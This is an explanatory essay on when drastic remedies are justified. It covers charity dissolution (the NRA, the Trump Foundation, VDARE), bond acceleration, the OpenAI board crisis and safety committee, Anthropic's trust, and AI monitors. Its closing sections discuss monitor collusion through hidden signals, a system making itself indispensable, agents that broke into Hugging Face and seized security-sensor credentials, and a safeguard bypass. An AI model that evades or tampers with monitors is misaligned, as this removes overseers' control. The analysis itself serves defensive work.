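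Dissolution can be wrong even when guilt is certain. Suppose an organization's leaders steal 10 a year, while its legitimate work is worth 50 a year to its members. Dissolution would prevent the theft but also end the work, for a net loss of 40 a year. H, the net harm averted by ending a dangerous organization, is therefore negative, and no amount of evidence could justify dissolution. Replacing the leaders might prevent 8 of the 10 in theft and cause 1 in disruption, for a net gain of 7. If the organization were a sham charity that did no legitimate work, dissolution would prevent all 10 in theft and be the better choice.

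James had argued that being a sham is enough for dissolution but is not required. In her brief, quoted on the blog New York Business Divorce, she pointed out that the word "sham" does not appear in the statutes. Cohen replied that meeting the statutory conditions lets a court consider dissolution but never requires the court to order it.

Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association* makes a stronger criticism, that the judge took little notice of the allegations about the board. A board that tolerated theft under one chief executive may tolerate it under the next, so removing LaPierre may prevent much less than 8 of the 10. Philip Hackney, a law professor quoted in The NonProfit Times' *Judge Rules N.Y. Can't Dissolve NRA*, thought it fair to ask for dissolution but said that dissolution "made little sense" for an organization of the NRA's nature and size.

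The remaining claims went to trial in January 2024, just after LaPierre announced his resignation. In February the jury found that he had cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about $1 million, and that there had been cause to remove him. National Review's *Judge Temporarily Bans Wayne LaPierre from Leading NRA Again* reports that in July Cohen banned him from leading the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an independent monitor.

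In the final judgment of December 2024, Cohen ordered 13 reforms and refused seven others that James wanted, according to Insurance Journal (2024). He also ordered LaPierre to repay $4.35 million and the former treasurer $2 million, with interest at 9 percent a year. The NRA had to hire an outside consultant, change its board elections and bar anyone who served on its audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from ever rejoining it. It also has to tell members each year what its leaders spend on first-class travel, according to The Trace (2024). The NRA paid no fine. The executives' repayments go to the NRA, so the remedy compensates the members whom dissolution would have hurt.

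ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant* reports that LaPierre and the NRA need the court's approval to settle his debt for less than the full amount. In the New York Appellate Division's *People of the State of New York v. The National Rifle Association* (2026), five judges unanimously upheld this condition because LaPierre had controlled the organization for decades. They also upheld the ban, reasoning that someone who resigns just before trial remains "free to return to his old ways". LaPierre's lawyer told reporters that he would appeal again, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

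### The Trump Foundation and VDARE

The Donald J. Trump Foundation was much easier to close. It gave grants and, according to the attorney general, had no employees and had never held a board meeting. *People v Trump* (2018), a decision by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, describes allegations that Trump used the foundation's money, most of it from outside donors, to settle his businesses' legal obligations. He also allegedly let his presidential campaign decide in 2016 which veterans' charities would receive $2.8 million from a televised fundraiser, and when.

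Trump had wanted to close the foundation himself after his election in 2016. The Conversation explains that he needed the approval of the attorney general, then Eric Schneiderman, who refused to give it during the investigation. A foundation that closes early can give away its assets before a court has decided what its directors owe, so an overseer may need the power to prevent a closure as well as to order one.

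In November 2018 Judge Saliann Scarpulla let the dissolution claims go ahead and urged the two sides to agree on terms, which they did the next month. The New York Supreme Court's *People of the State of New York v. Trump* (2019) records the result. Eight charities shared the foundation's remaining $1.78 million equally, and Trump had to pay them another $2 million for letting his campaign use the fundraiser. Scarpulla did not award the full $2.8 million because the money had eventually reached veterans' charities. She also declined to add a penalty because Trump had accepted conditions on any future role in a New York charity, including a board with an independent majority.

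The NRA's alleged losses were much larger than the Trump Foundation's, so the size of the wrong does not explain why only the foundation closed. The public lost very little when the foundation ended, because other charities could spend its money just as well, and both sides wanted it to close. Because they agreed, no judge had to decide whether the accusations met the test that Cohen later applied to the NRA.

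James is now seeking to dissolve the VDARE Foundation, which ran an anti-immigration website. According to Courthouse News Service, she alleges that its board has always consisted of relatives and close friends of its founder, Peter Brimelow. She also accuses Brimelow and his wife, Lydia, of buying a castle in West Virginia with the charity's money and living in it. Judge Sabrina Kraus of the New York Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claims against the couple in *People v VDARE Found., Inc* (2026), having rejected the foundation's own motion earlier that month.

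VDARE's case also shows that an organization can close long before a court rules. Denver Gazette's *Letitia James sues anti-immigration group for misusing charitable funds* (2025) reports that Brimelow announced in July 2024 that the attorney general had "murdered" VDARE. This was more than a year before James asked a court to dissolve it. James alleges that Lydia Brimelow was still soliciting donations for VDARE in July 2025, so the closure may have been less complete than the announcement suggested. Still, a strict test for dissolution gives little protection to a small charity that cannot survive the investigation.

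### Trustees for bondholders

A company that borrows from thousands of investors by selling bonds usually appoints a bank as trustee to act for all of them. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, the trustee only has to do what the bond contract lists, such as passing on notices, until the company defaults. During that time it can generally rely on the company's certificates that the company is keeping its promises. After a default, the trustee has to use its powers as a prudent person would in managing their own affairs.

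The most important of these powers is acceleration, which means demanding the whole debt at once. If a company breaks a promise other than the promise to pay, the trustee or the holders of 25 percent of the bonds can typically send it a notice of default. The company then has a fixed period, often 60 days, to fix the breach. If it doesn't, the trustee or the same share of bondholders can accelerate the debt, although a majority can usually waive the default.

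Few companies keep enough cash to repay all their debts at once. Suppose a business is worth 130 and owes 100 over the next ten years, but has only 5 in cash. It is solvent, but a demand for immediate repayment could force it into bankruptcy unless it quickly found a new lender. Other lenders' contracts often let them demand repayment too, so a dispute over one group of bonds can spread to all of a company's debts.

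This happened to Windstream, the telecom company mentioned earlier. In 2015 it moved much of its network into a separate company and leased it back. One of its bond contracts restricted such deals, so Windstream had its parent company, which the contract did not bind, sign the lease. Windstream kept making its payments, and nobody gave notice of a default for more than two years. Aurelius, a hedge fund that held more than a quarter of one group of bonds, gave notice in September 2017. Windstream then got the majority it needed to waive the default by issuing new bonds to investors who agreed to the waiver.

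In February 2019 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled for Aurelius. Windstream's subsidiaries were still using the network and paying for it, so in substance they had leased it, whatever the documents called the arrangement. Windstream had also broken the contract by issuing the new bonds, which made the waiver invalid. It owed Aurelius about $310 million immediately, and the ruling put it in default on other debts. Ten days later it filed for bankruptcy with more than $5 billion of debt.

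Windstream looked solvent because it was paying its bills, but it was heavily indebted and its traditional business was shrinking. It might have gone bankrupt a few years later anyway, so the ruling did not cause all of the losses. Furman also found that Windstream had broken its promise. The case is troubling mainly because Aurelius did not have to show that the breach had done serious harm, or that a smaller remedy would have been inadequate. Critics also suspected that Aurelius was the kind of overinsured lender described earlier.

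Borrowers soon began adding protections to new bond contracts. Investors who send a notice of default may have to declare that they are not "net short", meaning that they would not gain more from a default than they would lose. If the company goes to court with evidence that the declaration is false, the 60-day period stops running. Many contracts also forbid a notice of default more than two years after the company publicly reported what it did. Aurelius waited about two years and five months, so that rule would have blocked its notice.

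These clauses give companies new ways to escape their promises. A company can gain time with a doubtful accusation that a bondholder is net short, and an investor with an ordinary hedge may hesitate to sign the declaration. The two-year limit helps bondholders least when a breach is hard to recognize, as Windstream's was. Requiring evidence that the breach harmed the bondholders would address the lack of proportion more directly, but would make the threat slower and less certain.

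### Clauses that disinherit challengers

A no-contest clause in a will or trust disinherits any beneficiary who challenges it. Suppose a father's will includes such a clause and leaves his daughter $100,000, and she would inherit $500,000 if a court found the will invalid. If she challenges the will and fails, she loses the $100,000. Ignoring legal fees, she gains on average from a challenge only if her chance of winning is above 20 percent. If the will left her $250,000, she would need a chance above 50 percent. The clause would have no effect if the will left her nothing, so a father who wants to deter a challenge has to leave her some money.

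The threat is highly credible because nobody has to decide whether to carry it out. But it also protects bad wills. If the daughter's brother pressured their father into signing the will, he could have pressured him into including the clause too. A daughter with a 15 percent chance of proving the pressure would probably not contest the will.

Many states therefore refuse to enforce a no-contest clause against someone who had probable cause for the challenge, even if the challenge fails. The Uniform Probate Code, another model law, includes this exception. Under a common definition, a challenger has probable cause if a reasonable person with proper advice would have seen a substantial likelihood of success. The clause still applies to baseless lawsuits, but the daughter with a 15 percent chance might not qualify for the exception. She also has to risk her inheritance before she can be sure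 how a judge will apply the definition.

States differ widely on whether to enforce no-contest clauses in wills. Florida does not enforce them. New York enforces most of them and recognizes probable cause only for claims that the will is a forgery or that a later will revoked it. However, New York lets a beneficiary question the witnesses and the lawyer who drafted the will without triggering the clause, so she can check her suspicions before taking a step she cannot undo.

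A settlor may also try to use a no-contest clause to stop beneficiaries from suing a dishonest trustee. Courts are reluctant to enforce the clause in that case, because no attorney general oversees a private trust and the beneficiaries may be the only people who would notice a theft.

### Is dissolution too hard to obtain?

Under the reasoning in the NRA case, a judge asked to dissolve a charity considers whether its misconduct harms the public, whether milder remedies would be enough, and what innocent members would lose. New York courts apply the usual civil standard of proof to dissolution cases, so their caution comes from what the attorney general has to prove. The judge weighs the stakes separately, which partly answers Kaplow's objection that a fixed standard of proof ignores them.

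Critics can reasonably say that the test makes dissolution nearly unusable against a large membership organization. James could cite no earlier case like the NRA's, and lawyers who knew the field had given her request little chance. Most of the important precedents are between about 60 and 130 years old, according to New York Business Divorce. A charity also becomes harder to dissolve as it gains innocent members, much as a bank becomes harder to close as it grows. Its leaders can then steal from the same members whose presence helps protect the charity from dissolution.

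But dissolution would have been a poor way to deter LaPierre, because it would have mainly harmed members who had already lost money. Removal, repayment and a ban penalized him directly. The Cato Institute makes the related point that the law gives attorneys general power over charities largely to advance the causes donors chose to support. The test also allows dissolution of organizations that prey on outsiders or do little legitimate work. In 2021, a New York appeals court approved the dissolution of Northern Leasing without a trial.

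A court can treat dissolution as the last option without first trying every other remedy. In the Northern Leasing and Oliver Schools cases, judges could see from the evidence that the harm was part of how the business operated. If they had waited for milder measures to fail, more customers and students would have lost money.

The milder remedies were slow in the NRA's case. LaPierre kept his job for more than three years after James sued, and the reforms came almost a year after he left. If an attorney general could quickly have an independent person take temporary control of a charity's spending, there would be less need for dissolution, and using that power by mistake would do far less damage than a mistaken dissolution. Because Cohen refused to appoint a monitor, the NRA's own board is responsible for most of the reforms, with a consultant to advise it. If the board ignored the reforms,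 James or a successor could return to court with evidence that replacing the leaders had not been enough.

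## Nonprofit boards that can halt an AI company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. To raise money, it later created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. The board did so in November 2023 but had to reverse the decision within five days.

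### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, from the board, and he left with Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. In later testimony, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the episode "amateur city" and said the board should have contacted Microsoft first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

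Nadella responded the next day by sending Altman a message from Microsoft's top lawyer, who had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could open on Monday and take in OpenAI's staff. According to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, Microsoft estimated that absorbing them would cost about $25 billion. Nadella offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from joining Google or starting a rival.

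That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Under the merger, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever recalled being very unhappy about the idea and said the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

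By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he publicly expressed regret that day. The board gave way on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had fired Altman resigned.

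Removing a manager is usually milder than closing an organization, but the staff's threat to leave forced the board to choose between taking Altman back and losing the company. The threat was credible because Microsoft's offer meant the staff would lose little by leaving.

Suppose replacing Altman and keeping the staff was worth 10 to the mission, and failing was worth -5 because the directors who tried would lose their seats. The attempt made sense only if the chance that the staff would accept it was at least one in three. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan.

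The FDIC also plans in secret before it closes a bank, but it uses the time to find a buyer. OpenAI's directors had no merger partner, no permanent successor and no understanding with Microsoft when they acted. Sutskever had sent his evidence only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Secrecy prevented Altman from acting first, but it also meant the directors couldn't find out how the staff would react.

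The failure also gave Microsoft some influence over who would oversee OpenAI next. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Another person he had suggested later joined. Nadella testified that Altman and others had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

### The case against Altman

Much of this testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He asked the court to remove Altman and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit $150 billion in damages. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

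Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for firing Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her description of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candor and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors friendly to Altman left the board. Altman denied being dishonest.

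Murati gave the directors much of their evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay because she thought firing him would do more harm than good. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report her testimony that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She still pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the firing, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

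The 52-page memo also relied heavily on one source. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described, he said it had not occurred to him. Ten accusations from one person are much weaker evidence than ten from independent sources. But the directors could judge from their own dealings with Altman whether he resisted their oversight.

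Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. More interviews would have given the directors better evidence, but each one would have increased the chance that Altman found out. The new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

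On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

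### "Consistent with the mission"

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it "even more directly than that". Many people took the remark as proof that the directors were reckless.

There is a serious argument that OpenAI's board should be willing to let the company end. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. In its charter, a public statement of its principles, the company promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. A merger with Anthropic might have been defensible on similar grounds. And if the directors could never accept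 the end of the company, its executives could block any decision by threatening to leave, much as a bank can ignore a supervisor that would never close it.

But this shows only that destroying the company could serve the mission in some circumstances. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with Toner, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". The directors complained about Altman's honesty and management, and Toner's account of the firing did not mention any AI system that was about to cause a disaster.

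Even a director who thought OpenAI was dangerous had to consider whether the danger would outlast the company. The staff could move to Microsoft, which already had a stake in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written by industry analysts during the crisis, estimated that the move might delay the work by only four to six months.

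The share of harm averted, d, was probably small. If a few months' delay averted 2 percent of the harm, the action threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1 percent to about 34 percent. The collapse might even have increased the danger, making d negative, because the same people would have continued their work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above them.

This estimate assumes that nearly everyone would have gone to Microsoft and been as productive there as before. Some might have joined other companies, and a team that has to rebuild its tools loses time. A merger with Anthropic could also have raised d by putting OpenAI's models under leaders the directors trusted more. But most of the staff had threatened to follow Altman, and Anthropic could not have made them stay. Toner's principle was sound, but on the evidence available, letting OpenAI collapse would probably have done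 little for the mission.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and that the nonprofit kept control of it. Neither attorney general had to go to court, because the threat of doing so was enough.

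The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, gives OpenAI's nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of nonprofit directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

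The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and its strongest named measure is halting a release. It may do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, but the memorandum does not require it to halt anything.

The rule about stockholders lowers the chance of danger at which the committee would act. Suppose a needless delay causes losses of 10, with 9 falling on stockholders and 1 on users, while a correct delay prevents 990 of harm to the public. If the committee counted every loss, it would act when the chance of danger was above 1 percent. If it ignores stockholders' losses, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. Between those two figures, it would sometimes order delays whose expected losses exceed the expected harm they prevent. This bias may still be useful, because the committee gets most of its information from a company with strong reasons to release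 quickly.

The nonprofit also holds stock in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a 10 percent fall in the company's value would cost it about $20 billion that it could have given to good causes. The memorandum excludes stockholders' financial interests and makes no exception for the nonprofit, so a director cannot count that money as part of the mission.

Several other terms are meant to keep the committee independent. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and see the information its directors receive. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement.

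### How the committee has used its power

The committee predates the agreement. Fortune (2024) reported in September that OpenAI had given it the power to delay launches and that Altman had left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. It had four members by the time of the restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Kolter said they considered the whole range of safety problems, including chatbots that might damage people's mental health and models that could help someone build a weapon.

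Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that in many other cases it had delayed a release by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. These requests for information resemble the lower steps of an enforcement pyramid. They burden the company little, and managers have a reason to answer them fully because the committee can order a longer delay.

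Two requests are too few to show how well the committee works. Without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and what the company changed as a result, outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented harm or held up sound products. Managers may not have resisted because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for delays they had little reason to oppose.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, assessed the arrangement in September. It called Kolter's testimony encouraging but doubted that the committee was independent or well informed enough. Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI still had to name a second such director within about a month, and the two people it added in July had joined both boards. The coalition counted six of the ten directors as having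 commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

The committee's members all work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security". The coalition asked whether anyone had told the committee about warning signs before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

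OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of that incident. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, defended the structure more broadly at the trial in May, testifying that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" while the nonprofit makes grants. Lopatto and Field (2026) report Kolter's description of several safety teams at OpenAI, and a total of about 200 people who work on safety. The committee can draw on their knowledge without hiring many people. But those employees report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and a few analysts of its own could tell the committee when to distrust what it hears from them.

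The coalition's point about the two boards matters most if the company defies the committee. The nonprofit could then remove the company's directors, but nine of the nonprofit's ten directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. The nonprofit's directors could also narrow the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general, although taking away the committee's power to halt releases would break the agreement.

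### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives its outside overseers power over its board rather than over particular releases. It is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's directors may pursue stockholders' profits together with the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they do not have to set profits aside in safety decisions.

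Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they elect has grown over time. They can also remove directors. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

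The trustees also advise the company, but they act mainly through the directors they appoint. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the managers. That is close to what OpenAI's board did in 2023, and Anthropic's staff and investors could respond as OpenAI's did. But the trustees can choose, years before a crisis, directors who share their concerns, so they may never need to remove anyone.

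Stockholders may be able to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) reports that, until November 2025, one way to change the trust required 75 percent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares, and another required majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred stock.

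Requiring 75 percent of stockholder votes to override the trust protects it if its supporters, such as founders or employees, hold more than a quarter of the votes. The rule gives very little protection if founders and employees side with the other investors, as OpenAI's employees sided with Altman and Microsoft. An override also has a legitimate use, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue their own aims. But stockholders are most likely to use it when the trustees are about to cost them a lot of money, whether or not the trustees are right.

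| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Dismiss the chief executive | Delay or halt a release | Elect and remove directors |
| Who could defeat it | Staff and Microsoft, by leaving together | Managers who withhold information, or the nonprofit's other directors | A large enough majority of stockholders |
| Known use | One dismissal, reversed in five days | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 | Appointing a majority of the board |

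### Delaying a release or ruining a company

A power to delay one release is much easier to justify using than a power that might ruin the company. Suppose a flawed model would do 200 units of harm, while a month's delay would do 2 and give the company time to find and fix the flaw. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 1 percent. If ruining the company would do 1,000 units of harm, it would be wrong even if the flaw were certain. The company's future models might also be dangerous, but ruining it might not prevent them, because the staff could build them somewhere else.

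Other people also have little reason to fight a short delay. Employees keep their jobs and their managers, and few would resign over a month's delay. Competitors may gain some customers but not the whole research team. Because the committee can approve the release later, it can act on weak evidence without defending an irreversible decision.

But the committee's power to halt a release is best suited to dangers that begin when the public gets a model. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so halting a release would not have stopped them. The committee also oversees development and can require other safeguards, but it can use that authority only if it knows what is happening inside the company from week to week. Part-time directors who mainly review finished models are likely to learn of a danger too late to prevent it.

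If managers mislead the committee, delaying releases one at a time is also a poor remedy, because the next review will depend on the same people. The nonprofit would instead need to use its power to replace the company's leaders, and it could prepare for this better than the board did in 2023. Before acting, it could choose a successor whom the staff respect, find out what major investors would do, and have outside investigators interview witnesses.

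Delaying a model may become harder as more money is at stake. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the committee halted the company's most important model for six months just before the sale, employees and investors could lose billions of dollars, giving them much the same reasons to resist as they had in November 2023.

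## AI monitors that can halt a system

An AI monitor may have to judge a million sessions a day, whereas a bank supervisor may close only a handful of banks in a year. A session here is one user's conversation with a model or one task the model works on. If the monitor halts every session it flags and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 sound sessions, it will still halt about 100 sound sessions a day.

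A monitor may be acceptable even if most of its halts are needless. Suppose one session in a million is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 percent of those but also flags one safe session in 10,000. A flagged session then has about a 0.9 percent chance of being dangerous. If a needless halt wastes 1 unit of a user's work and a dangerous session would do 1,000 units of harm, halting is justified when the chance of danger is above about 0.1 percent, so the monitor should halt every session it flags.

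Shutting down the whole model after each flag would be much harder to justify. At a million sessions a day, the same monitor would raise a false alarm about every 14 minutes. To cause only one needless shutdown a year, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 365 million sessions. The developer could hardly check that rate in advance, because even a year of normal use would produce only about one false alarm.

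### Audit, replace or shut down

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind might respond when a monitor flags a model's behavior. They would usually not let even an extremely confident monitor shut down the model. A shutdown is so costly that nearly every flag would have to be correct, and they think few monitors could meet that standard. Instead, they would start an audit to investigate more closely whether the model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The audit could lead to a shutdown.

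They make an exception for uses where a fast response is critical. This is the same choice, discussed earlier, between acting at once and checking again. A model drafting a report can do little harm during an hour's audit, but an agent controlling a company's payments could empty an account before the audit began.

The monitor can also block a single action and replace it. A weaker but more trusted model might supply the replacement, or the original model might try several times and the monitor would choose the least suspicious attempt. If every attempt looks suspicious, there is more reason for an audit. Replacing an action by mistake does very little harm to the user, who may only get a slightly worse answer.

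Blocking an action is not always safe. If an AI system is steering a car toward a wall, someone or something else has to take the wheel. A highly capable system may also run a process in a way that a weaker substitute cannot handle. Shah and colleagues point out that a system planning to misbehave later would have a reason to make itself indispensable, much as some banks are protected because they are too costly to close. They suggest regular drills in which the substitute takes over.

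Audits also take time, so developers need to keep the number of flags down. Shah and colleagues propose using a fast monitor that passes anything doubtful to slower, more accurate ones. Suppose the first monitor flags 1 percent of sound sessions, or 10,000 a day, and the second clears 99 percent of those. That leaves 100 for people to audit. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take about 33 hours a day, enough work for four or five people.

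Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, expect this burden to become harder to manage as AI systems grow. A less sensitive monitor would create less work but miss more dangers, and monitors already miss many problems. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

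### Letting monitors vote

Chemical plants and power stations have a similar problem with automatic shutdowns. A needless shutdown is expensive and can be dangerous, so engineers often install three sensors and program the plant to shut down only if at least two detect a problem.

Suppose three AI monitors each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of sound sessions and miss 5 percent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Any given pair of monitors will both raise a false alarm in 1 percent of 1 percent of sound sessions, or 0.01 percent. There are three such pairs, so a two-of-three vote raises a false alarm in about 0.03 percent of sound sessions. By the same reasoning, it misses about 0.7 percent of dangerous ones.

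| Rule for halting a session | False alarms | Missed dangers | Needless halts per million sound sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% | 29,700 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 300 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% | 1 |

A two-of-three vote raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangers than a single monitor. Requiring all three monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses one danger in seven. Halting whenever any one monitor raises a flag misses very few dangers but causes too many false alarms.

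As with a second check, these gains depend on the monitors making different mistakes. Monitors that use similar AI models probably learned from much of the same data, so an unusual but harmless request may trigger all three, and a trick that gets past one may get past the others. The next table shows how the two-of-three vote performs if all three monitors make some of their errors together.

| Share of each monitor's errors that all three make together | False alarms | Missed dangers |
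|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| One-tenth | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Half | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| All | 1% | 5% |

If the monitors share only a tenth of their errors, the vote produces four times as many false alarms as it would if their errors were independent. The second and third monitors add expense without any benefit if all the errors are shared.

A developer can make shared errors less likely by using models from different companies or by giving each monitor different evidence. For example, one monitor might read the system's written reasoning while another watches its network traffic. Shah and colleagues also advise monitoring a model with techniques that weren't used to train it, because the monitor is mainly there to catch what training failed to fix.

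An AI monitor might cooperate with the system it watches. To make this harder, Shah and colleagues suggest rewording the system's output and removing irrelevant details before the monitor reads it, so that the two cannot easily exchange hidden signals. Developers can also test the monitor with fabricated examples of bad behavior. To help a dangerous system much, the monitor would have to let nearly all real misbehavior pass. If it could not tell tests from real cases, it would probably let the fabricated examples pass too, and developers would notice.

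Monitors can also fail together if the system tampers with them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also obtained credentials for sensors in OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that it needed overlapping, independent controls and should expect models to attack its controls.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

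The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Willison (2026), who was running a program that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still available. Most users therefore had a less capable substitute.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had used this method to find several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

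If those tests are a fair guide, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But the tests came after the order, and Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the danger was small. A government that had just learned of one way around the safeguards could reasonably worry that there were more serious ones. However, outside experts and government testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before the release, and they found no method that worked broadly.

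Anthropic also objected that the same standard would stop nearly every new model, because all of them have narrow weaknesses of this kind. A weakness found in every model, safe or dangerous, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no reason to act. A useful standard would have to distinguish serious weaknesses from trivial ones. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its criteria are how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could discover it.

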